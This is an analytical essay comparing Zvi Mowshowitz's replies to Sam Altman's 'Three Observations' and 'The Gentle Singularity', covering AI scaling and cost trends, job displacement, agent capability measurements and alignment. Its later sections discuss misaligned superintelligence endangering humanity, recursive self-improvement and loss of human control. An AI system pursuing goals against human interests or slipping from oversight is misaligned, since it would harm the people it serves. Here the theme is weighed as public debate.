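# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Sam Altman's "Three Observations" and "The Gentle Singularity"

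## What Altman argued, and what Mowshowitz accepts

In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published two short essays on his personal blog about the future of AI, "Three Observations" and "The Gentle Singularity." Both predict that AI will progress very fast, and that people will live through the change without great difficulty and mostly benefit from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, answered each essay passage by passage. He accepts much of Altman's forecast about the technology but rejects most of the comfort Altman draws from it.

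Altman calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "weakly defined term" and uses it loosely to mean a system that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A singularity is a period in which AI drives technological change so fast that the future becomes hard to predict, though Altman uses the word for a gradual process.

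Altman published "Three Observations" (2025) on 9 February 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its central claim about prices on his blog the same day. Mowshowitz replied that month in the first third of "The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales", a post that also covers other OpenAI business, including Elon Musk's bid for the company. Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on 10 June, as Maxwell Zeff (2025) reported for TechCrunch the next day in "Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year". Mowshowitz devoted a whole post, "The Dream of a Gentle Singularity", to that essay.

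In February Mowshowitz called Altman's essay "a cartoon villain speech" and accused him of pretending to have forgotten that building things smarter than people is unlike building other tools. In June, by contrast, he began by thanking Altman for sharing his thoughts, which he found helpful and in many places good, before raising objections. Both posts quote a few lines of Altman at a time and then comment, sometimes in a paragraph and sometimes with a single word or a joke. This format suits quick reactions better than sustained argument, and some of his comments need explaining. Altman appears never to have answered either post in public. Mowshowitz has continued to write about him, and in *OpenAI #16* (2026) he used the words "No trust" to sum up a long magazine article on Altman's trustworthiness.

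### The three observations

The February essay rests on three claims about the economics of AI. Altman's first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which are data, training compute (the computing work of building the model) and inference compute (the computing work of running it). Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence. If one such gain means going from $10 million to $100 million, the next takes a further $900 million and the one after that a further $9 billion.

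Altman presents this as good news, because the gains are predictable and he sees no point at which they stop. A sceptic could read the same formula as showing steeply diminishing returns. The formula is compatible with both readings because it doesn't specify how much each gain is worth. It also goes a little beyond the evidence Altman cites. The "scaling laws" are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict a model's error at tasks such as guessing the next piece of text, not its intelligence.

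Later data fit the general shape. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard the research group updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The top score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute should produce linear gains like these. Fivefold growth is 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so 14 points a year is about 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute. For models without reasoning, however, Epoch AI's trend is 6 points a year, or roughly 9 points per tenfold increase. The constant k therefore depends on methods as well as spending,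 and one change of method can more than double it.

Mowshowitz does not dispute the first observation, but he says that even someone who fully accepts it learns less from it than they might think.

Altman's second claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compares this with Moore's law, the trend in computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. Over three years, Moore's law yields a factor of 4, while Altman's rate yields a factor of about 1,000.

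His example is the price per token, which he says dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. (AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word.) The listed prices show a much smaller drop for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output. VentureBeat's *What OpenAI's new GPT-4o model means for developers* gives GPT-4o's launch prices as $5 and $15, and ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's GPT-4o updates* records a later cut to $2.50 and $10. The 150-fold figure fits a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announcement priced at 15 cents and 60 cents.

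To reduce input and output to one number, Andrew Ng (2024), in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, assumed that 80% of tokens are input and 20% output. Applying his blend to all four price lists gives the following, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model and date of price | Input | Output | Blended price | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 30.00 | 60.00 | 36.00 | – |
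| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 7.00 | about 5x |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 9x |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 150x |

The figure matches GPT-4o mini exactly, so Altman probably meant that model and named the wrong one. The claim is still wrong if the comparison starts from a more expensive version of GPT-4. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists a version for longer documents at double the standard price, and GPT-4o was at most 24 times cheaper than that.

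The slip matters less than it seems, because neither comparison holds the level of AI fixed. GPT-4o was a better model than GPT-4, so a ninefold fall understates how far the price of GPT-4-level AI had dropped. OpenAI reported that users on a public leaderboard preferred GPT-4o mini's chat answers to GPT-4's. This is some evidence that the small model had caught up, though chat preference is only a rough test of equal ability. A 150-fold fall in sixteen months would be about 43-fold a year, far more than the tenfold yearly fall Altman uses it to illustrate.

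Better tests fix a score on a benchmark (a standard set of problems) and track the lowest cost of reaching it. Epoch AI first did this with data up to early 2025 and found that the cost fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a much slower fall, 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It priced the whole benchmark run instead of a single token, which raises the measured cost of newer models because they write far more tokens per answer. Its data also start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. The newest estimate, in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman found that the cost of a given performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the cost of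 electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. Altman's tenfold rule is well within the range of these estimates.

The rule describes a level of AI that has already been reached, but Gundlach and colleagues found that over the same period the cost of running the best models available rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as the models grew and reasoned for longer. Technical progress also explains only part of the fall in price. The same researchers attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. In one example of competition, on 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, five weeks after announcing the model. According to Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Luna at its old price would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart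 of quality against cost.

Mowshowitz also accepts the second observation and, if anything, thinks it is cautious. He expects costs to fall faster than the trend if capabilities keep rising, and to keep falling for a while even if capabilities stall. There is little evidence for the faster decline. Epoch AI found the steepest drops in the last year of its early data, but later estimates cluster near tenfold, and none of them separates years of fast progress from years of slow progress.

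The third claim is that the "socioeconomic value" of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential, so Altman sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. His conclusion depends almost entirely on this claim, because ordinary exponential value would not be enough to keep investment growing. In its simplest form, the first observation is I = ln R, where I is intelligence and R is resources. If value V grows exponentially with intelligence, so that V = e^(aI) for some constant a, then V = e^(a ln R) = R^a, which is merely a power of resources. If a is 1, doubling the resources doubles the value. If a is one half, a hundredfold increase in spending brings only a tenfold increase in value, and investors would have good reason to stop.

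Altman's third observation is that the value of intelligence grows super-exponentially. Suppose V = e^(I²), where I = ln R. Then V = R^(ln R), and the exponent rises with resources, so each doubling of spending multiplies value by more than the last one did. On that assumption, more investment is always justified. The first two observations describe trends that people have measured, but Altman gives no data or argument for the third.

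Mowshowitz addresses this weakness, writing that the third observation may or may not be right because "linear intelligence" is difficult to define. For many purposes, he argues, a worker needs only *enough* intelligence, and in many human jobs a genius is barely more efficient than a competent colleague. For other purposes, returns become super-exponential once intelligence passes some threshold. This account seems more plausible than Altman's. Mowshowitz also objects to the word "socioeconomic" because it implies that superintelligence would affect nothing else. When Altman adds that the effects on society "will be significant", Mowshowitz compares this to remarking that a nuclear bomb would affect a district's nightlife.

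Events since then have not settled the third claim. Investment has kept growing. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, though the second figure is down from about sixfold in 2023. But at the end of November 2026, Matt Phillips (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that spending on AI had slowed sharply, even though use surged as token prices fell, as Altman had said it would. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that spending growth was slowing fastest among the heaviest users. Altman's third observation is about AI's value to society, but his conclusion about investment depends on revenue to investors. The two can differ because a price war passes much of the value to customers.

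The rest of the February essay describes what these trends could mean for daily life. Altman asks readers to imagine an AI agent that can do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and have no big ideas of its own. He then asks them to imagine a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. He expects AI to spread through the economy as the transistor did, with the gains shared so widely that people stop thinking about the companies behind it. He writes that life in 2025 will go on much as it did in 2024, but that the long-term changes will be huge. He grants that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and raises the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. He hopes that by 2035 any one person will be able to command intellectual capacity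 equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

### The June essay

Altman is bolder about timing in *The Gentle Singularity*. He begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and says the least likely part of the work is already done. He then makes three forecasts, each a little more hedged than the one before: 2025 *has seen* agents that do real cognitive work, 2026 *will likely* bring systems that can arrive at novel insights, and 2027 *may* bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Because he regards these as the fundamental limits on human progress, he thinks good government could then deliver almost anything else.

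This forecast rests on three self-reinforcing loops. In the first, researchers already use AI to speed up AI research, which Altman calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI helps to build successively better AI. In the second, the value that AI creates pays for more data centres to run stronger AI. In the third, people would make the first million humanoid robots the old way, but those robots could then mine, drive and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity once the building of data centres is automated. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a second.

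Altman's best argument that the singularity will be gentle is that exponential progress has no breaking point. It "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards ..." he writes. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times larger in five years, and five years ago it was about 3% of its present size. This is true at every point on the curve, so there is no moment when everything breaks. People in 2020 would have found an accurate account of 2025 hard to believe, but they lived through the change one year at a time. Wonders become routine, and then people expect them. Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he says the world will grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before, and people will still care more about other people than about machines.

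The argument works for a steady exponential, but it fits poorly with the loops Altman describes. If AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in one month, as he suggests it may, then the doubling time itself shrinks, and the curve ahead looks steeper from 2030 than it did from 2020. Such a curve can still be mathematically smooth while leaving people less and less time at each step.

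Altman warns that a small misalignment, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm, and he proposes two steps toward a good outcome. The first is to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as a robust guarantee that AI systems will pursue "what we collectively really want" in the long run. His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves users' short-term impulses at the expense of their lasting preferences. The second step, which sensibly comes after safety, is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, so that its owners don't keep the benefits to themselves. Society would set broad bounds, users would have a lot of freedom within them, and people would correct their mistakes as they went.

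### Common ground

Mowshowitz and Altman hold similar views on the pace of the technology. Mowshowitz calls the dated forecasts bold, though he notes the word "may", and he answers the passage on self-reinforcing loops with "Yep." He lists what it implies, from recursive self-improvement to a parallel economy of robots, and says Altman's timeline "seems to be AI 2028". The phrase refers to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from two months earlier in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. He also notes that Altman's energy figure agrees with Epoch AI's independent estimate of 0.3 watt-hours, and that computing efficiency is improving rapidly.

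Mowshowitz even accepts Altman's exponential curve. Altman finds it reassuring that the world looks so ordinary with superintelligence so near. Mowshowitz says this is "how exponentials work", or else the calm before the storm, since the world would become strange only once superintelligence was built.

Altman and Mowshowitz disagree about what very capable AI would do to people once it exists. Altman expects people to adapt, as they did to the industrial revolution, while Mowshowitz replies that nobody adapts to competing with something sufficiently more capable than themselves. Altman lists solving alignment as the first step but offers no method for it, and Mowshowitz regards that omission as fatal to the plan. Altman also expects cheap and plentiful superintelligence to keep power dispersed, but Mowshowitz asks what would keep power in human hands at all.

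## Whether people can adapt to the change

Altman thinks people will adapt to superintelligence because they have adapted to every earlier technology. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that amazement fades quickly. People who marvelled that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. His main precedent is the industrial revolution, after which workers moved into new kinds of jobs, and he expects people to "figure out new things to do and new things to want" again. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would call many modern jobs fake, and hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us but satisfy the people who do them.

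Altman also argues that human work would keep some value even if machines did it better, because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. The earlier *Three Observations* names qualities he expects to be valuable, including determination, resilience and a sense of what is worth doing.

### Why life still looks normal

If Mowshowitz is right that the world will turn strange only once superintelligence exists, the calm of 2025 or 2026 is no evidence about the years after it arrives. The point is sound, but it also means that nothing that happens before superintelligence could count against his own forecast.

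Altman's forecast has a similar defect. The singularity he describes can begin while daily life carries on as usual, so almost any new capability can count as a sign of it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, arguing that no AI yet sets its own goals or sustains itself. Much of this dispute is about what "singularity" means. In the version that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised, it is an unmistakable break.

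Mowshowitz's second explanation for the calm, which is easier to test, is that "People Don't Do Things", meaning that they haven't learned what the existing systems can do. He thinks this is mostly why mid-2025 had so few AI-assisted scams, deepfakes and cybercrimes, and so few giant gains in productivity. He rejects Altman's remark that most of us are "pretty used to" AI, and admits that even he hadn't found time to work out everything he could do with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus. He says people take the easy gains and then stop noticing how much they have left unused.

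*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, supports him. It found that 55% of workers don't use AI for their work even once a month. Only 9% of workers save eight hours a week or more, and they account for over half of the total time saved. Better-educated, better-paid and more senior workers save far more time than others, and savings also vary widely by industry.

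Slow adoption also supports Altman's "gentle" thesis, because if adoption takes years, people have years to adjust. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, was sympathetic to the thesis because important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market. In June 2025 he saw no sign of Altman's short timeline in broad economic data or in how fast businesses were adopting AI. People have less time to adjust as AI turns into agents that carry out whole tasks, because an employer can then buy an agent without waiting for staff to learn anything.

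### Tools and competitors

Mowshowitz also rejects the industrial revolution as a precedent. He argues that earlier tools gave people more to do by making them more capable. Superintelligence would be an agent more capable than its users, and when new jobs appear, "an AI does the new job too." He grants that people can get used to a great deal, but not to something that kills them, takes the resources they need to live, or outcompetes them at everything. He thinks the farmer would understand modern jobs well enough once someone explained them, and would group many of them with the luxuries of the king's court.

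Economists' standard reply is the theory of comparative advantage. A person who is worse than AI at every task can still find work while AI is scarce, because employers gain most by saving the AI for the tasks where its lead is largest. The reply fails if AI becomes very cheap. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for $5, an employer who cares only about the result won't pay a person more than that. If the price of that AI falls tenfold a year, as Altman claims in his second observation, the most the employer will pay drops to 50 cents after one year and 5 cents after two. Cheaper goods would make up for part of the loss, but Altman says in *Three Observations* that the price of land may rise dramatically. His forecast of nearly free intelligence therefore fits badly with the precedent he cites, because the machines of the nineteenth century couldn't do most of the new jobs that industry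 created.

Both Altman and Mowshowitz make an exception for work that people want done by other people. Mowshowitz writes that AI will do everything better "except insofar as the thing doesn't count unless a human does it." They disagree about how much of the economy such work could support, and neither offers an estimate.

Mowshowitz's main example is chess. At first people beat machines. Then machines beat people, but for a brief period a person and a machine working together could still beat a machine alone. After that the person added nothing. He uses this history to argue against Altman's suggestion that people will gradually "merge" with AI, since a merger makes sense only while the person contributes something. People still play chess against each other, though, and as Mowshowitz points out, they want opponents who aren't using a computer. Chess therefore supports Altman in that people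 stay interested in each other, even though, as Mowshowitz argues, they stop being useful. But it is a poor model of most work, because nobody needs the best possible chess move the way a patient needs the right diagnosis.

Mowshowitz thinks diagnosis is going the same way, and that a doctor who overrules the AI is arguably already doing harm on balance. A randomised trial partly supports him. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 doctors and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it missed most of its advantage. But they had no training in using the model, whereas the researchers wrote the prompts when it worked alone, so training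 might close some of the gap.

AI's lead over unaided doctors has since become very large. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2025) reported that its system got 85.5% of very hard cases right, against an average of 20% for doctors who worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI. These figures don't show whether a doctor using the system would do better than the system alone. To improve on it, the doctor would have to correct some of its wrong answers, which make up about one in seven, without changing its right ones.

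### Whether companies can choose to build helpers

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI responded to fears of replacement by saying that whether AI complements workers or substitutes for them is a design choice. Mowshowitz replied that month that a single developer has this choice as long as it stays in control of its AI, but that a developer who builds only helpers will be "absolutely destroyed" by one who builds substitutes. He thought the same was true of countries. He expected every laboratory to rush towards substitution because that is where the money is, and he thought OpenAI couldn't hold back alone even if it wanted to. It would need international coordination, which Mowshowitz said he would welcome but OpenAI would have to call for.

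The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), who attended the same summit, also thought that AI could complement human abilities but was not developing that way. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, hoped that AI would help people do their jobs better and take over the work they don't want to do, according to New India Abroad's *AI a 'complement' not 'replacement'*. But employers decide what to automate, and they have little reason to automate only the tasks that workers dislike.

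By June 2026 Altman had moved some way towards Mowshowitz's position. He and OpenAI's chief scientist published a plan, *Built for broad benefit*, in which they wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expect people to keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. They also concede that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, and call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. This is close to the condition Mowshowitz had set. Yet the first of the plan's three goals is an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI believes that AI may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki describe this system as working alongside their staff, but they don't explain why OpenAI, or a less scrupulous rival, would keep employing people if the system could do the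 work alone.

Heavy automation hasn't always reduced human work so far. Every's *After Automation* (2026) describes a company of almost 30 people that has automated everything it can, from coding to customer service, and has more for people to do than ever. This is weak evidence about a whole economy, because the company is small and made up of enthusiasts. Its experience also fits the middle stage of Mowshowitz's chess story, in which people and machines do best together.

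### What Mowshowitz's quotations leave out

Some of Mowshowitz's scorn depends on where he stops quoting Altman. He quotes the statement that "In the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different," with its examples of people who love their families and swim in lakes. He objects that people did all those things in 1000 BCE, so Altman is promising only that people will be alive. But he leaves out Altman's next sentence, which begins "But in still-very-important-ways" and predicts a decade wildly different from any before it. Without that sentence, Altman seems to play down the change far more than he does. Mowshowitz's complaint that Altman promises very little still holds, since Altman never explains why family life and lakes would be safe from the other changes.

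The second omission matters more. Altman writes that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and Mowshowitz replaces this passage with an ellipsis. He later sums up the essay as a promise of wonders with no downsides that people can't easily fix, which is harder to defend once the passage is restored. But Altman concedes there only that old jobs will disappear, which doesn't answer Mowshowitz's main objection that people wouldn't get the new jobs Altman assumes they will.

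### How the dated forecasts have done

The pace of progress determines how long people have to adapt, and Altman's record of predicting it is good. He forecast that 2026 "will likely" bring systems capable of novel insights. Mowshowitz called this bold, depending on what counted as novel. Scientists now turn to AI for ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages about scientific work that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that those exploring new directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. The study didn't count how many of ChatGPT's suggestions led to discoveries.

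AI agents have also reached the level Altman described in February 2025, when he asked readers to imagine software agents that could "eventually" handle tasks of up to a couple of days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers.

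The exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold gains.

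Ordinary work inside AI companies is harder for agents than METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported for TechRadar that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running models. If they succeed about half the time at around three hours, their horizon is roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. The gap widens when the agents have to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam extrapolated the benchmark trend to 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That makes the internal figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone,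 an objection Naam discusses, which would lower the success rate at every length. But Naam's 80% measure is closer to what matters for jobs than a 50% measure, because an employer who wants to replace a worker needs reliability.

Agents are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This leaves people some of the work that depends on judgement, for as long as the weakness lasts.

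The third dated forecast, that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, isn't due yet. Physical work is still a bottleneck in science. Hall reported in the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

Observers disagree about whether AI is already shortening the time people have to adapt. Naam found that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the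 increase to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the estimate and said that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If he is right, people will have much less time to adapt than they had during the industrial revolution, however much they could eventually adapt to.

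### How much faster scientists work

To support his account of the takeoff, Altman says scientists already report being "two or three times more productive" than before AI. In response, Mowshowitz quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why their wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. Mowshowitz then includes an answer from OpenAI's o3-pro model, with reasons why pay lags behind output and a guess of perhaps a 10% rise in pay. Neither Hanson's question nor the model's answer tests the claimed productivity gain.

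For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. In a 40-hour week, a scientist who saves seven hours does the old week's work in 33. If the other seven hours are equally productive, output rises to 40/33, or about 1.2 times what it was. To double output, the scientist would have to save 20 hours, and to triple it, nearly 27. Altman gave his figure more than a year before the survey, when the tools were weaker, which makes the gap between the two harder to explain.

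His scientists may still have been telling the truth about themselves. If savings among scientists are as uneven as Lazer and colleagues found them to be among workers in general, a few heavy users could have doubled their output while the average barely rose. Counting hours saved also leaves out any research that a scientist couldn't have done without AI. But the scientists in the survey spent substantial time checking AI's output and had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so faster thinking didn't always lead to finished results. Liao and colleagues found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT about scientific work, and speeding up those tasks does little to shorten a six-month experiment.

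A trial could settle how large the effect is. Researchers would give AI to some laboratories and withhold it from others for a year or two, then have independent reviewers count the findings that held up. The larger dispute needs a different test, because a tool that doubles a worker's output and an agent that will soon replace the worker can look the same at first. That test would compare AI alone with AI plus a trained person in many occupations, and repeat the comparison as the models improve. Altman's precedent holds if the person keeps adding something in most occupations, or if people who lose one job find others that employers don't soon automate too. It fails if the person stops adding anything in one occupation after another, as happened in chess.

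## Whether the essays face the alignment problem

The dispute about jobs assumes that AI systems do what the people running them want, and alignment is the problem of making them do so. Mowshowitz's complaint about Altman's treatment of alignment changed between the two essays. In February 2025 he accused Altman of concealing the risk that people might lose control of AGI, because Altman had once described superhuman AI as a threat to human existence but now wrote about AGI without mentioning that risk. In June Altman put solving alignment first on his list, and Mowshowitz objected that he hadn't said how to do it.

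### Altman's earlier warnings

In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought such a system was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through malice, since resources that people need are useful for most goals.

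Altman repeated the warning as OpenAI's chief executive. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), he wrote that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, but that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential." That May, he and two colleagues described future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). He also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the statement in full.

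But Altman had let the subject drop before 2025. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer and didn't correct him, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. Mowshowitz alludes to this exchange in his February reply when he says Blumenthal must have been right that "existential" meant jobs.

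The clearest support for the charge comes from comparing two of Altman's texts. In 2023 he wrote that superintelligence could do terrible harm if it were misaligned or if an autocratic regime gained a decisive lead in it. *Three Observations* still warns about autocratic regimes but leaves out misaligned AI. It mentions "AGI safety" once, without explaining the danger.

Mowshowitz goes further and says Altman is *pretending* not to understand the danger. Altman clearly leaves the danger out, but Mowshowitz is guessing at his motive. Altman may have become less worried between 2023 and 2025, although he announced no change of mind. He may also have thought an essay on economics was the wrong place for the subject, but that excuse is weak because the essay mentions mass surveillance, the price of land and, in a footnote, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

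### The disputed sentences of February

Altman writes, "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear," and then turns to public policy and public opinion. Mowshowitz answers, "No it bloody does not," tells Altman to stop pretending that his technical problems are solved, and calls the claim a lie.

Altman probably meant the road to more capable systems. Earlier in the essay he says that spending more money brings continuous and predictable gains, and a month before publishing it he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He had been much less confident about safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned and complained that safety was taking a back seat. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI", according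 to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. That reply is compatible with the essay if the clear road covers only capabilities, but if it includes safety, Altman reversed himself within nine months and never explained why.

Even on the kinder reading, the sentence is misleading. Altman contrasts a clear technical road with unsettled questions of policy and opinion. Alignment is largely a technical problem, so a reader who knows nothing else about it will assume that it too looks fairly clear. Mowshowitz has good reason to object, but the sentence is a lie only if Altman meant it as Mowshowitz took it.

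Two paragraphs later, Altman writes that some "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" will probably be unpopular. He still wants to move towards individual empowerment, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. Mowshowitz paraphrases this as OpenAI announcing that it will endanger the entire species against the public's overwhelming wishes, because otherwise "China Wins."

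This paraphrase departs from the text in two places. Altman includes limits on AI among the things he expects to be unpopular. He had warned in 2023 that OpenAI's decisions would involve "more caution than many users would like," and the February sentence looks like a shorter version of that warning. Mowshowitz nearly reverses this, making the lack of caution the unpopular thing. A decision to press ahead could count as one of Altman's "major decisions," but not as one of his "limitations."

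Altman also never names China in the essay, and he doesn't argue there for speed. He fears governments controlling their own people through surveillance, and he contrasts this with giving individuals more control, including by releasing more open-source models. Mowshowitz had some reason to read this as being about a race, because seven months earlier Altman had written a Washington Post article about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. In it he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time," as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, and he did name China. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore a fair inference about Altman's politics, though it summarizes this passage poorly.

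Mowshowitz is also right that Altman describes two likely futures, one in which individuals hold the power of AI and one in which authoritarian governments do, and leaves out a future in which nobody controls AI. He is right, too, that Altman asks for the public's opinion on how to integrate AGI into society but never on whether to build it.

### A goal without a method

In "The Gentle Singularity," Altman's first step was to make AI reliably serve people's collective long-term wishes. Mowshowitz approved of the goal but asked, "how the heck do you propose we do that?" He added that any solution would also have to still work once superintelligence was widely available, since Altman wants to put it in as many hands as possible.

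*The Gentle Singularity* omits OpenAI's earlier outline of an alignment method, which is odd. In 2023 Altman wrote that the company would use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models and monitor complex systems, and later to come up with better alignment techniques. The essay also doesn't mention that he wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, or that he said the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

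Mowshowitz admits that a method for alignment wasn't the point of the essay. A short essay can reasonably leave out the engineering, but this one promises a *gentle* singularity, and the promise depends on the engineering. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence would not be gentle. Then

P(gentle) = P(aligned) × P(gentle, given aligned).

Nearly everything Altman writes about adaptation and abundance concerns the chance of a gentle outcome if alignment is solved. If that chance is 90% and the chance of solving alignment in time is 50%, the overall chance of a gentle outcome is 45%. Better arguments about adaptation could raise that estimate to 50% at most. Altman gives no estimate of the chance of solving alignment and no reason to think it is high.

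### Social media feeds

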